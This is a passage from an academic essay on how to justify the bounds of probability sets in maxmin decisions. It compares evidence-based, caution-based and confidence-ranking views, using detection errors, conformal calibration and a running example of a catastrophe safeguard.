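where β is the permitted chance of failure, m is the number of uncertain quantities, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. With one or two quantities, halving the radius takes four times as much data. With ten it takes 1,024 times as much. The constants depend on how quickly extreme outcomes become rare, and the theorem behind the formula assumes that they do so faster than exponentially. No finite sample can confirm this, because it concerns outcomes more extreme than any in the sample. A person worried about catastrophe is being asked to assume something about exactly the part of the distribution that worries her.

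Guo replaces both parts of the construction with learned ones. One model predicts the baseline, and a second predicts a suitable radius from features such as sample size and volatility. Split-conformal calibration then corrects the radius using T earlier problems for which the distance between the predicted baseline and the true distribution can be measured. For each earlier problem, the analyst subtracts the predicted radius from the measured distance. For 95% coverage, she sorts these differences from smallest to largest, takes the one at rank 0.95(T + 1), rounded up, and adds it to the predicted radius for the new problem. With 99 earlier problems, this is the 95th smallest difference. With fewer than 19, the rank is higher than the number of problems, so the radius is infinite.

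The method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it requires the earlier problems and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived was equally likely. Guo's experiments, all run at a stated confidence of 95%, show how much the method depends on this kind of similarity. In 25,000 simulated problems about how much stock to order, the calibrated set contained the true distribution 95.5% of the time on average, with a range of 84.4% to 98.3% across combinations of demand pattern and sample size. In another experiment, a model predicted the distribution from its context. The calibrated set contained the truth in about 94.7% of problems when the new contexts fell within the range of the training data, in 76.2% when they lay above it, and in 19.4% when the model had the wrong form. A safety margin raised the last figure only to 33.2%.

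Adaptive rules did better than fixed ones when conditions changed. In a simulated sequence of 1,500 observations with an abrupt shift, a rule that widened its set after each miss recovered within 123 observations and ended with coverage of 94.9%, while a fixed rule had coverage of 59.3% and never recovered. But the adaptive rule adjusts in response to misses, so it is little help to someone who cannot tolerate even one.

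A ball wide enough to include the true distribution also includes every other distribution at that distance, so it can contain more than the evidence leaves open. In *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026) point out that when an analyst fixes the measure of distance in advance, the ball may include many damaging distributions that the data do not support, and maxmin then guards against those. They correct this by changing the shape of the ball. For each outcome in a held-out sample, they compute the probability that the predictive model gave to outcomes no larger than that one. If the model were right, these values would spread evenly between 0 and 1. Where they bunch together, the method moves probability to correct the error, and it applies the same correction to every distribution in the set. Their proof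 that the resulting radius is valid assumes that outcomes lie in a known bounded interval and that the calibration data are independent draws.

Guo notes that a smaller radius can be enough if the analyst wants only a correct upper bound on the loss from one decision. Such a radius depends on the options and the losses, so two people with identical data but different decisions would choose different sets. Using the smaller radius may be sensible, but the set then no longer reflects only what the data leave open.

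### Models that the data could not tell from the baseline

In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) argue that economists credit the people in their models with too much knowledge. The usual assumption that people know the true model of the economy in effect gives them an infinite history to learn from. Real people have short histories, so they should want decisions that work well under any model they could not reliably tell from their own. Anderson and his co-authors recommend this as a practical way to specify the set of priors, which Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem leaves open.

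The measure they use is the detection error probability. A statistician sees a sample of T observations drawn from either a baseline model or one alternative, and picks the model under which the sample has the higher likelihood. The detection error probability is the average of her chance of picking the alternative when the baseline produced the sample and her chance of picking the baseline when the alternative did. It is 50% for two identical models, since she can only guess, and it falls towards zero as the models become more different or the sample grows.

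The simplest case has independent, normally distributed observations. Measure them in standard deviations, and let the mean be 0 under the baseline and d under the alternative. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio, alternative over baseline, is then

d(x₁ + … + x_T) − Td²/2.

Under the baseline, this has a mean of −Td²/2 and a standard deviation of d√T. The statistician errs when it comes out positive, which happens with probability Φ(−d√T/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The case in which the alternative is true is a mirror image, so the average error is also

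Φ(−d√T/2).

A detection error of 10% requires d√T/2 to equal 1.28. With 100 observations, d is then about 0.26, so a decision maker who admits every alternative with a detection error of at least 10% guards against shifts in the mean of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation. With 400 observations, the limit falls to 0.13. If she lowers the minimum error to 5% and keeps 100 observations, the limit rises to 0.33.

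### What detection errors say about asset prices

The best-known application is to the puzzle that American shares have returned far more than safe bonds, a gap that standard models can explain only if investors are extraordinarily averse to risk. Thomas Tallarini had matched the returns by setting a coefficient of risk aversion at around 50. Robert Lucas objected that nobody finds values that high when studying how people choose insurance or diversify their savings. In *Doubts or Variability?*, Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009) suggested that the coefficient measures doubt about the model of consumption growth rather than dislike of known risks, so they judged its size by detection errors.

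One study used 235 quarters of consumption data, from 1948 to 2006, and two baseline models. In the first, consumption is a random walk with drift, so shocks are permanent. In the second, it fluctuates around a fixed trend, and shocks slowly fade. The aim was to reach the Hansen–Jagannathan bound, which is the least variability in investors' valuations that could account for the observed returns. Okubo (2018), in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, reports that detection errors between 1% and 5% were enough to reach it, and uses the normal formula to find the exact values. The random-walk model needs a risk-aversion coefficient of 50 and the trend model needs 250, which correspond to detection errors of 3.0% and 2.8%. The two coefficients therefore represent almost the same amount of doubt, although they look like very different attitudes to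 risk.

Small doubts can also reduce welfare substantially. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture that reworks these calculations, uses the random-walk baseline and a detection error of 10%. The worst-case model lowers expected growth by 0.167 standard deviations, from about 0.50% a quarter to 0.41%. Removing both risk and doubt would be worth about 8.9% of consumption to the cautious consumer, compared with 0.25% for removing risk alone.

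It is less clear whether the evidence leaves these models open. The standard error of average growth is one standard deviation divided by √T, so the formula puts the worst case for a 10% detection error 2.56 standard errors below the estimate. A 95% confidence interval extends only 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which corresponds to a detection error of about 16%. At the 3% detection error needed to account for share prices, the worst case is almost 3.8 standard errors below the estimate. QuantEcon describes the worst-case growth rates for detection errors between 5% and 20% as within or very near a two-standard-error band, but at 5% the worst case is 3.3 standard errors below the estimate.

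The two standards differ because a detection error is an average over samples that might have occurred, while a confidence interval is calculated from the sample that did. The baseline uses the growth rate that best fits the observed data. Those data are about 27 times as likely under the baseline as under the worst-case model for a 10% detection error, and more than 1,000 times as likely as under the worst-case model for a 3% error. The baseline has this advantage partly because it was fitted to the same data, and a few decades of growth may be a poor guide to the next few. Still, a statistician who looked only at these data would hardly say that they leave the 3% model open.

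### Choosing the set before the decision

Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, object to the order in which Hansen and Sargent proceed. Hansen and Sargent choose a parameter value, usually for a penalty on distant models rather than a hard limit, solve the decision problem, and then compute the detection error of the resulting worst case. If the worst case is too easy to detect, they try another value. The resulting set therefore depends on the decision problem. Balter and Pelsser want to define the set before solving that problem, using the properties of a hypothetical test.

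In their test, the analyst fixes the chance of wrongly rejecting the baseline, say at 5%, and the chance of correctly detecting the alternative, say at 80%. She admits every alternative that the test would detect less often than that. For shifts in the drift of a random process, measured in units of its volatility, the limit is

k = (Φ⁻¹(0.80) − Φ⁻¹(0.05)) / √T = 2.48/√T.

They prove that the same k works even if the shift varies over time in response to earlier outcomes, which allows for distributions shaped quite differently from the baseline. For a share index with a volatility of 20% a year and a T of 25 years, the limit is 0.496, so the investor must allow for expected returns almost 10 percentage points below her baseline. With a T of 100 years, she must allow for returns about 5 points below it.

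Their T, however, is the number of future years over which the analyst expects the structure of the baseline to hold, not the length of any existing record. Balter and Pelsser argue that she has already used the past data to estimate the baseline, and that the past cannot guarantee anything about future changes. This seems right, and it is a problem for the view that bounds report evidence. Two analysts with the same data may choose 25 years and 100 years because they disagree about how soon the world will change.

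### What the data do not settle

In the running example, the upper bound depends on these choices. Suppose the decision maker treats the past T periods as independent trials, each with the same probability p of catastrophe, and no catastrophe occurred in any of them. The 95% upper confidence limit for p is then 1 − 0.05^(1/T), the value at which T periods without a catastrophe would have a 5% chance. She could instead take 1% as her baseline and admit any higher probability whose detection error over T periods is at least 10%.

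| Relevant periods | Upper bound from a 95% confidence limit | Upper bound from a 10% detection error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 95% | 81% |
| 10 | 26% | 20% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 3.6% |

After 200 clean periods, the confidence limit is below the break-even probability of 2% and the detection limit is above it. A maxmin decision maker therefore declines the safeguard if she uses the confidence limit and adopts it if she uses the detection limit. Both standards are meant to include what the evidence leaves open, yet they lead to different choices on the same evidence. With the detection limit, she would need more than 900 periods before she could decline.

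The confidence level matters as much as the method. After 100 periods without a catastrophe, the upper limit on its probability is 3.0% at 95% confidence, 2.3% at 90% and 1.6% at 80%. The limit equals the break-even probability at about 87% confidence. Nothing in the record favours 90% over 80%. The convention of using 95% at least stops people from choosing a level to suit the answer they want, but it isn't based on evidence about catastrophes.

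The confidence level describes how often the procedure succeeds over repeated samples, not how sure she is that p lies below the limit. Someone who reads "95%" as her own credence that p is below 3% has added a prior. The defenders are right that a person can calculate a confidence limit without having any credence in the catastrophe.

The analyst must also choose the family of models. A shift in a constant mean is easy to analyse, but the true error might lie in how persistent shocks are. Hansen and Sargent (2016) therefore changed their method in *Sets of Models and Prices of Uncertainty*. The analyst can name particular alternatives, such as a different speed at which growth returns to normal, and expand the set to include these and other models statistically close to them. This makes the set more relevant to what people fear, but someone has to specify those fears before anyone computes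 a detection error.

The baseline matters even when the data can barely distinguish one candidate from another. In the consumption data, the coefficient that measures how slowly shocks fade is 0.98, with a standard error of 0.01, where a value of 1 would make the process a random walk. If the detection error is 3% for both baselines, the worst-case model built around the random walk lowers median consumption by about a quarter over 60 years, because the shortfall in growth keeps accumulating. The one built around the trend lowers it by about 6%. Barillas and colleagues are right that equal detection errors make the asset prices of the two models similar, but a planner who cares about consumption 60 years from now would still have to choose between the baselines.

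Someone also has to decide which observations count. A century without a disaster from advanced AI contains almost no years in which advanced AI existed. If none of the past periods is relevant, T is zero and the detection error is Φ(0), or 50%, for every alternative, so any error standard below 50% excludes no alternatives. The confidence limit is also 100%. A strict adherent of this view would then use the vacuous set, and under maxmin she would pay up to 100 units for the safeguard. If she uses an upper bound below 100%, it must come from something other than the record.

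A harder version of the problem arises even when the record is long. A model can agree with the baseline about every past period yet give the catastrophe a probability of 30% from tomorrow onwards. No past observation can help distinguish it from the baseline, so its detection error over the past record is 50%, however long the record. Hansen and Sargent exclude such models by limiting the total departure from the baseline over the future as well as the past, and the confidence limit excludes them by assuming that p never changes. Both methods therefore exclude these models by assuming that the future will resemble the past. People usually have good reasons for that assumption, but it is a claim about which futures are likely, and it is the claim most in dispute when the danger comes from a new technology.

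### Good's test

In 1952, Good proposed a test that anticipated Sims's advice to check the beliefs that a bound implies, and Hansen and Sargent quote it at the head of their paper. Good suggested that a minimax solution is "reasonable if and only if the least favorable initial distribution is reasonable" according to one's body of beliefs. The least favourable distribution is the prior that makes the expected loss of the best available option as high as possible. In many problems, the minimax option is also the best choice for a Bayesian who holds that prior, so a person can judge the option by judging the prior.

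In the safeguard problem, that prior sets the probability of catastrophe at the upper bound, which is 5% for a set based on 100 periods and a 10% detection error. If she regards 5% as a sensible estimate, she can accept the recommendation to buy the safeguard. With no relevant periods, the least favourable prior makes the catastrophe certain. Hardly anyone would call that reasonable, so the set fails the test even though she followed the evidence carefully when constructing it.

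Whether the test brings credence back depends on what "reasonable" means. If the least favourable prior has to match her own credence, she needs a precise credence before she can use minimax, and then she has no use for minimax. Good's wording allows a weaker reading. She may find 5% reasonable, 1% equally reasonable and 60% absurd, without having settled on any figure. She then has to judge which priors she can take seriously, but she does not need a precise credence. She bases that judgment on everything she believes, not only on the sample.

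Detection errors look like an attempt to answer Good's question with statistics. The standard is that a worst-case model is reasonable if the data could not easily have exposed it, which can conflict with what people find reasonable. Past data cannot expose a model that fits them and predicts disaster from tomorrow, yet most people would reject that model unless they had some reason to expect the change. The worst-case model that accounts for share prices has consumption growing at 0.37% a quarter instead of 0.50%. The postwar record is strong evidence against that rate as a description of the past, but many people would find it reasonable as a forecast. They would be relying on beliefs that the 235 quarters of data do not contain, perhaps that an ageing workforce will slow growth.

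The evidence view therefore works well for the urn and the lost files, where counting fixes the bounds and most people share the remaining assumptions. With samples, the bounds depend on the data and on a confidence level, a family of models, a baseline and a view of which observations are relevant. For an unprecedented catastrophe, the data contribute very little, and a decision maker who wants an upper bound below 100% has to rely mostly on her own judgment. She can do that without naming a precise credence, but she cannot say that the bound merely reports the evidence.

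## The view that bounds express caution, not belief

On this view, the bounds behind a maxmin choice reflect both what a person knows and how much she dislikes not knowing more. Someone told that a catastrophe has a probability between 0 and 10% might plan for 10%, or might decide that planning for 7% is cautious enough. An upper bound of 7% need not mean that she thinks 8% is impossible, or even less likely than 6%.

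*Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) turns this idea into a theory. It adds the decision maker's information, which Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem leaves out. The decision maker learns that the true distribution lies in a set P, and she ranks pairs (P, f), where f is an act. She can therefore compare the same act under different information, such as a bet on drawing black from an urn that is half black and the same bet on an urn she knows nothing about.

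They prove, from axioms close to Gilboa and Schmeidler's, that she values an act by its minimum expected utility over a second set, φ(P), which they call the selected set. P is objective, while φ is subjective, like her utility function. Two more axioms ensure that φ(P) lies inside P. One requires her to treat a single known distribution as ordinary risk. The other requires her to prefer act f to act g given P whenever she would prefer f under each distribution in P alone. She therefore never guards against a distribution that her information excludes, but she may ignore some that it allows.

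### Larger sets and greater caution

Gajdos and colleagues use simple bets to compare people's aversion to imprecision. Person B is more averse than person A if, whenever A prefers known odds to a set of probabilities for the same bet, B does too. Suppose a bet pays a prize if no catastrophe happens. In one version, bettors know that the chance of winning is 93%. In the other, they know only that it lies between 90% and 100%. Someone who selects the whole range treats the second version as a 90% chance and prefers the first, while someone who selects only the midpoint treats it as a 95% chance and prefers the second.

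With one further axiom, about how people treat coin tosses built into an act, B is more averse than A exactly when A's selected set lies inside B's for every P. A and B may have different attitudes to risk. Each of these bets has the same two prizes, so the choice between settings depends only on the chance of the better prize, not on how much either person fears losing money. Earlier definitions could compare only people with the same utility function.

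In the theorem, however, "aversion to imprecision" is a label for a pattern of choices. Suppose someone hears "0 to 10%" and drops everything above 3% because she doesn't find it credible. Her selected set is smaller than that of someone who keeps the whole range, and if she narrows every set this way, she counts as less averse to imprecision. But she dropped those priors because of a judgment about probability. Gajdos and colleagues allow for this when they write that φ(P) reflects attitude and also "the processing of some given information". The general theorem therefore cannot show that bounds express caution rather than belief.

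### Shrinking the set towards its centre

A special case comes closer to doing so. Gajdos and colleagues add axioms of continuity and independence, and one of invariance, which makes her selection depend on the shape of P but not on where P lies. In their interpretation, she does not think the truth more likely to be in one part of P than in another. The selected set must then be

φ(P) = (1 − ε){s(P)} + εP.

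Here s(P) is the Steiner point, a kind of centre. It is the average, over all directions, of the farthest point of the set in each direction. In an interval, each end is the farthest point in half of the directions, so the Steiner point is the midpoint. In a polygon, sharper corners get more weight. For example, if all anyone knows about three outcomes is that the second is at least as likely as the third, the Steiner point gives them probabilities of 10/24, 11/24 and 3/24.

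The formula moves every distribution in P towards the centre until only a fraction ε of its distance remains. If ε is 0, she acts on the centre alone and maximises expected utility. If ε is 1, she acts on all of P. For an interval from L to U, the upper end of the selected set is

(L + U)/2 + ε(U − L)/2.

In the running example, if her information is that p lies between 0.1% and 3%, this upper end is 1.55% + 1.45% × ε. When ε is above about 0.31, the upper end passes the 2% threshold and she adopts the safeguard. Two people who agree completely about the evidence can therefore choose differently because their values of ε differ. The critics are right that the edge of the set decides the choice, but people can disagree about where the edge should be while agreeing about how likely the catastrophe is.

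The value of ε also affects how much a person will pay. Someone with an ε of 1/2 who hears "0 to 10%" will pay up to 7.5 units for the safeguard, as if she knew that p was exactly 7.5%. Someone with an ε of 0 would pay 5. Imprecision therefore raises the probability the more cautious person acts on by 2.5 percentage points, half the distance between the centre and the worst end. Gajdos and colleagues prove that this fraction is the same for every event and every body of information only if φ has the special form.

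People do not seem to be so consistent. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) cites a survey of experiments in which the same individuals avoid ambiguity in some problems and seek it in others. No ε between 0 and 1 can produce ambiguity seeking, because the selected set always contains the centre, so its worst case can't be better than the centre. A constant ε therefore describes behaviour approximately at best, though someone could still adopt one as a policy.

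### Different sets behind the same choices

The person who hears "0 to 10%" and has an ε of 1/2 acts on 2.5 to 7.5%, as does a fully cautious person who hears "2.5 to 7.5%". Both will pay up to 7.5 units for the safeguard. If neither had any other stake in the outcome, both would pay up to 2.5 units for a ticket that pays 100 units if the catastrophe happens. They make the same choice between any two options whose results depend only on whether the catastrophe happens. An observer who sees them choose in this one situation cannot tell how much of the 7.5% is belief and how much is caution.

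Siniscalchi (2005), in *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors*, shows that the problem affects maxmin preferences generally. The alternative representation is the α-maxmin rule, which gives weight α to an option's worst expected result over a set of priors and 1 − α to its best. If there are finitely many states and every prior in a maxmin set gives each state a probability of at least δ > 0, Siniscalchi proves that for every α between 1 − δ and 1, some strictly larger set produces exactly the same choices under the α-maxmin rule. A second construction produces the same choices from arbitrarily small sets if the rule exaggerates the worst case, which Siniscalchi calls "hyper-pessimism".

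All of the following combinations of set and rule therefore describe the same person.

| Set of priors | How she combines them | Probability she uses if the catastrophe hurts her | Probability she uses if it benefits her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% to 7.5% | Worst case only | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 0 to 10% | Half worst case, half midpoint | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 0 to 10% | Three quarters worst case, one quarter best case | 7.5% | 2.5% |
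| 4.5% to 5.5% | Three times the worst case minus twice the best | 7.5% | 2.5% |

The requirement that no prior gives a state zero probability matters because there must be room to enlarge the set. The entropy ball in the running example ran from 0 to 3.5%. If someone's choices reveal that range, no α below 1 can reproduce them, because any weight on the upper end of a larger set would raise the lower probability above zero. Shrinking an interval towards its midpoint would also raise it. Within these two families of rules, a lower probability of exactly zero therefore indicates full caution. A more general φ could still have selected 0 to 3.5% from a wider range.

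### Plausible priors

Siniscalchi looks for priors that do not depend on which row of such a table an analyst prefers. A prior is "plausible" if, over some collection of acts, the person chooses exactly as an expected-utility maximiser with that prior would, and no other prior fits those choices.

In the example, one such collection contains every act that pays at least as much without the catastrophe as with it, and she ranks these acts as if p were 7.5%. Another contains every act that pays at least as much with the catastrophe as without it, and she ranks these as if p were 2.5%. Her plausible priors are therefore 2.5% and 7.5%, whichever row describes her. An optimist who always used the best case over 2.5% to 7.5% would have the same plausible priors, but would apply 2.5% to the first collection and 7.5% to the second.

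An observer would elicit them by starting from an act well inside one collection, such as one that loses badly in the catastrophe. He would mix in a small bet on the catastrophe, then find the known chance of the same prize that she regards as an equally good addition. Her answer would be 7.5% from that starting point and 2.5% from an act that gains in the catastrophe. The procedure is easy to imagine with two outcomes, but with many the observer has to find an act inside every collection without knowing the collections in advance, and Siniscalchi describes it as merely a thought experiment.

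The method also needs an axiom that Siniscalchi calls No Local Hedging, which requires, roughly, that mixing two almost identical acts never provides a hedge. A maxmin decision maker who meets the other standard axioms satisfies it only if her set of priors has finitely many corners. If there are three outcomes and her priors form a disc around equal probabilities, almost every act has its own worst prior, shared only with rescaled versions of that act. Choices among those acts are too few to identify the prior, so she has no plausible priors. An entropy ball over three or more outcomes generally has a curved boundary too, so it fails the axiom. The method therefore works for lists of models but not for one of the most common ways of building a set around a baseline.

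Even where the approach works, plausible priors identify the set a person acts on, not the information she started from. Siniscalchi shows that under the α rule, plausible priors are mixtures of the extreme priors. With an α of 3/4 and a set from 0 to 10%, they are 2.5% and 7.5%. If she became fully cautious without learning anything, her plausible priors would move to 0 and 10%.

### What would separate belief from caution

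An observer can learn more by changing the information. If both people in the example hear "2.5 to 7.5%", the one with an ε of 1/2 will pay only 6.25 units for the safeguard, while the fully cautious one will still pay 7.5. The two causes also have different effects in an example from Gajdos and colleagues, where an investor divides her money between a safe asset, a risky asset with known odds and an asset with imprecise odds. In the cases they solve, less precise information makes her hold less of the imprecise asset and more of the risky one, whereas greater aversion to imprecision makes her hold less of both.

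Another approach uses repeated trials. *Perceived Ambiguity and Relevant Measures* (Klibanoff, Mukerji and Seo, 2014) considers someone who treats an endless series of trials as interchangeable. Suppose she can choose between a certain prize and the same prize paid unless the long-run frequency of accidents turns out to be close to 10%. If she strictly prefers the certain prize, she regards 10% as a possible frequency. A person who has shrunk a range of 0 to 10% would have this preference, while a fully cautious person who heard "2.5 to 7.5%" would be indifferent. In a supplement, Klibanoff and colleagues prove that bets of this kind recover the original set in a version of the shrinking model, provided the set is finite. The weight on the worst case then reflects aversion to ambiguity. The method could work for industrial accidents, but not for a catastrophe that ends the series, because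 there would be no long-run frequency to bet on.

An observer can also ask people which of their choices they regard as beyond dispute. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, use two rankings, one based on the choices a person makes when she has to choose and the other on the comparisons she considers uncontroversial. She makes an uncontroversial comparison only when every prior in her set supports it. Someone who works from 0 to 10% will find no price between 0 and 10 units at which buying the safeguard is clearly right or clearly wrong. Someone who works from 2.5 to 7.5% will say that buying is clearly right below 2.5 units and clearly wrong above 7.5. If they have to choose, both buy at any price up to 7.5 units. Frick and colleagues show that the two rankings together determine both the set and α, which choices alone do not. However,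 the observer must trust what people say about their own reasons.

An older version of this idea does not allow partial caution. *Objective rationality* (2016) uses an axiom called caution, which ensures that a person who has to choose uses the whole set of probabilities she considers plausible. Whether she may act on only part of that set is therefore a modelling assumption, and two reasonable models differ on it.

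### Sets wider than the information

The caution view explains well why people act on less than the full range of their evidence, but not as well why they act on more. Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos (2018), in *Dynamically consistent preferences under imprecise probabilistic information*, find that people who want to stick to their plans as they learn may have to use priors outside P. This is because dynamic consistency requires a "rectangular" set of priors, one that contains every combination of the first-stage and second-stage probabilities that its members give.

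Suppose a catastrophe needs two failures in a row. One model gives the first failure a probability of 10% and the second, if the first has happened, 50%. Another model reverses these figures. The catastrophe has a probability of 5% under both models and under every average of the two. The smallest rectangular set that contains both models also pairs 10% with 10% and 50% with 50%, so its range for the catastrophe runs from 1% to 25%. A maxmin planner who used that set would pay up to 25 units for the safeguard, even though her information implied a probability of exactly 5%. Her upper bound would come from her wish to plan consistently, not from a belief that 25% was possible or a dislike of imprecision.

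### When nobody can supply the information

A more basic difficulty is that the theory takes P as given. Gajdos and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not explain where such information comes from. Later work often takes P as given too. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) uses the α-maxmin model partly because it "directly takes the ambiguity set as input". In a laboratory, the experimenter supplies P by describing the urn, but nobody can supply it that way for an unprecedented catastrophe.

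Under the special form, a decision maker who takes P to be the vacuous set cannot rely on a low ε to bring the answer down to something usable. With two outcomes, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the centre of the vacuous set gives each a probability of 50%. The upper probability she acts on is 50% + 50% × ε, so even with no aversion to imprecision (ε = 0) she would pay up to 50 units for the safeguard. If she splits "no catastrophe" into two outcomes, the centre's probability of catastrophe falls to 1/3. Gajdos and colleagues themselves point out this dependence on the number of states. With an ε of 0, she would decline the safeguard at its price of 2 units only if she listed more than 50 outcomes and counted just one of them as a catastrophe, so her list of outcomes would determine the probability she acts on, as a prior would.

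The selected set in this case is also an epsilon-contamination set whose baseline gives all outcomes equal probability. Here ε represents dislike of imprecision, whereas in the first section it represented doubt about the baseline model. The set alone does not show which interpretation is correct.

She could instead build P from what she can defend to others. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* calls a choice objectively rational if the decision maker can convince others that she is right to make it, and gives axioms under which such a choice is at least as good as the alternative under every prior in a set. For a disputed catastrophe, that set would include every probability she could not persuade a reasonable opponent to give up. This method is workable and doesn't require a precise credence. But she must decide which opponents are reasonable, and it will be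 hard to exclude someone who insists on 60% without saying that 60% is not credible. So for unprecedented risks, the caution view can explain the difference between P and φ(P), but explaining the bounds of P requires some other view.

### Advising someone else

Whether a bound of 7.5% comes from evidence or from temperament matters a great deal when one person describes the risk and another decides, though it may not matter to a person who decides only for herself. Suppose an adviser concludes from the evidence that the probability of a catastrophe is between 0.1% and 3%. Her own ε is 1/2, so she would act on a range of roughly 0.8% to 2.3%, and she reports that range to a minister as the risk. The minister's ε is also 1/2. Either of them, working directly from the evidence, would adopt the safeguard, because the upper end of about 2.3% is above the break-even probability of 2%. But the minister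 mistakes the reported range for the evidence and shrinks it again, so he declines the safeguard because his upper end is only about 1.9%.

An adviser who raises the 3% to 5% "to be safe" makes the opposite mistake. A fully cautious minister will then pay up to 5 units instead of 3, believing that the evidence requires it. In both cases the adviser has misstated what the evidence allows, even if her own choice would have been sensible. She has also made a decision about caution that in most governments belongs to the minister.

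She could write a better report by keeping P and φ(P) separate. She can state that the evidence allows 0.1% to 3%, and that the safeguard is worth its price to anyone whose ε exceeds about 0.31. The minister can then decide how cautious to be. Some of her own caution will remain in the range, because choosing a confidence level is partly a decision about which errors to risk, so she should state the level with the range.

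## The view that bounds mark degrees of confidence

On the confidence view, a bound is a cut-off that the decision maker places on a gradual scale of credibility. Most people find some priors more credible than others, and they cannot name a figure at which credibility suddenly drops to zero. But if an adviser reports only that the probability of a catastrophe lies between 0.1% and 3%, the report does not distinguish 1% from 2.9%, or 3.1% from 100%. The upper bound of 3% means that the decision maker is confident enough, for the decision in front of her, that the probability is no higher. If more were at stake, she might require more confidence and raise the bound to 5% without changing her mind about the catastrophe.

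### From one number to a ranking of priors

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that people who prefer the urn with known contents choose deliberately and consistently, and described their behaviour with a simple rule. The decision maker has a best estimate, a wider set of distributions that still seem reasonable to her, and a number ρ between 0 and 1 that expresses her confidence in the estimate. She values each act at

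ρ × (expected payoff under the estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected payoff over the set).

Suppose her estimate in the running example is 1% and her reasonable range goes up to 3%. She then acts as if the probability were (3 − 2ρ)%. The safeguard breaks even at 2%, so she adopts it if ρ is below one half. The shrinking rule of Gajdos and colleagues has almost the same form, but they interpret their number as an attitude to imprecision.

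Ellsberg's ρ grades the estimate as a whole, whereas Gärdenfors and Sahlin grade each prior separately in *Decision making with unreliable probabilities* (1983), which develops a theory they had published a year earlier. In their original example, Miss Julie is invited to bet on three tennis matches. She knows that the players in the first match are equally good, and she knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she has heard that one player is far better, but not which. She might estimate each player's chances at 50% in all three matches, but she has much better grounds for doing so in the first. Gärdenfors and Sahlin give every prior a degree of "epistemic reliability". The decision maker discards the priors that fall below a level she finds satisfactory and applies maxmin to the rest. They did not give a formal account of how that level should depend on the decision.

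Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, replaces the single ambiguity set with a nested family of sets, which he calls a confidence ranking. He compares it to a scientific community, with a few leading scientists at the centre, then all full professors, then all active researchers. A judgment deserves high confidence if the whole community accepts it, but may have only limited support if the leading scientists alone agree on it. In the same way, the decision maker has high confidence in a judgment that holds for every prior in a large set. Fewer judgments hold across a larger set, so she gains confidence by giving up precision.

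A second element, the cautiousness coefficient, assigns one of these sets to each decision. Hill's maxim is that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a decision-maker needs in a belief to rely on it, so higher-stakes decisions call for larger sets.

### Three ranges and two sizes of decision

Suppose a decision maker has a little confidence that the probability of the catastrophe lies between 0.5% and 1.5%, more confidence that it lies between 0.2% and 3%, and a great deal of confidence that it lies between 0.1% and 5%.

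She faces two decisions. The large one is the running example, with a loss of 1,000 units and a safeguard that costs 2. In the small one, she could lose 1 unit of her own in the same catastrophe, and insurance that would repay a tenth of that loss costs 0.002 units. Both decisions break even when the probability of catastrophe is 2%, so a maxmin decision maker with a single fixed set would treat them alike.

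| Confidence | Range | Maxmin | Minimax regret | Most she would pay for the large safeguard under maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% to 1.5% | Decline | Decline | 1.5 units |
| Medium | 0.2% to 3% | Adopt | Decline | 3 units |
| High | 0.1% to 5% | Adopt | Adopt | 5 units |

If she relies on her low-confidence range for the small decision and her high-confidence range for the large one, then under maxmin she should refuse the insurance and buy the safeguard. A colleague may share all three judgments and still refuse both, because he is willing to act on low-confidence beliefs even when the loss is 1,000 units. Hill treats this difference between them as one of values. Experts can therefore supply the ranking, and a policymaker can decide how much confidence the decision requires.

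Some official reports already contain the material for such a ranking. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, uses findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The panel has high confidence that sensitivity is "likely" between 2.5 and 4 degrees, and medium confidence that it is "very likely" below 5. On the panel's scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Someone who relies only on the high-confidence finding must allow a probability of up to 34% that sensitivity exceeds 5 degrees. Accepting the medium-confidence finding as well lowers that bound to 10%.

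On this account, an upper bound of 5% is a one-sided probability judgment held with a certain degree of confidence, and the decision to act on it is a judgment about the stakes. But the same problem recurs at the outermost range. The decision maker has said nothing about a probability of 6%, or about what she would do if the loss were 100,000 units. Either her ranking continues outwards until it reaches the vacuous set, or it stops at a bound she has to justify in some other way.

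### Should the stakes matter?

Many theories of rational choice require that a person's willingness to bet on an event not depend on the size of the bet. Hill sees little reason to accept this requirement. Suppose someone knows that an urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black and 20 white ones. She might pay at most 100,000 dollars for a bet on black that pays 1 million dollars, but she could sensibly pay more than 10 cents for a bet on black that pays 1 dollar.

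Hill proves that a person can let her buying and selling prices vary with the stakes without exposing herself to a collection of bets that is certain to lose money. He starts from a group of conditions, close to Walley's, that make her prices match the lower and upper probabilities of a fixed set. One of these conditions is that her prices don't depend on the stakes. Hill replaces it with a weaker condition, that she accepts at lower stakes any rate she accepts at high stakes. Her prices then match a confidence ranking and a cautiousness coefficient.

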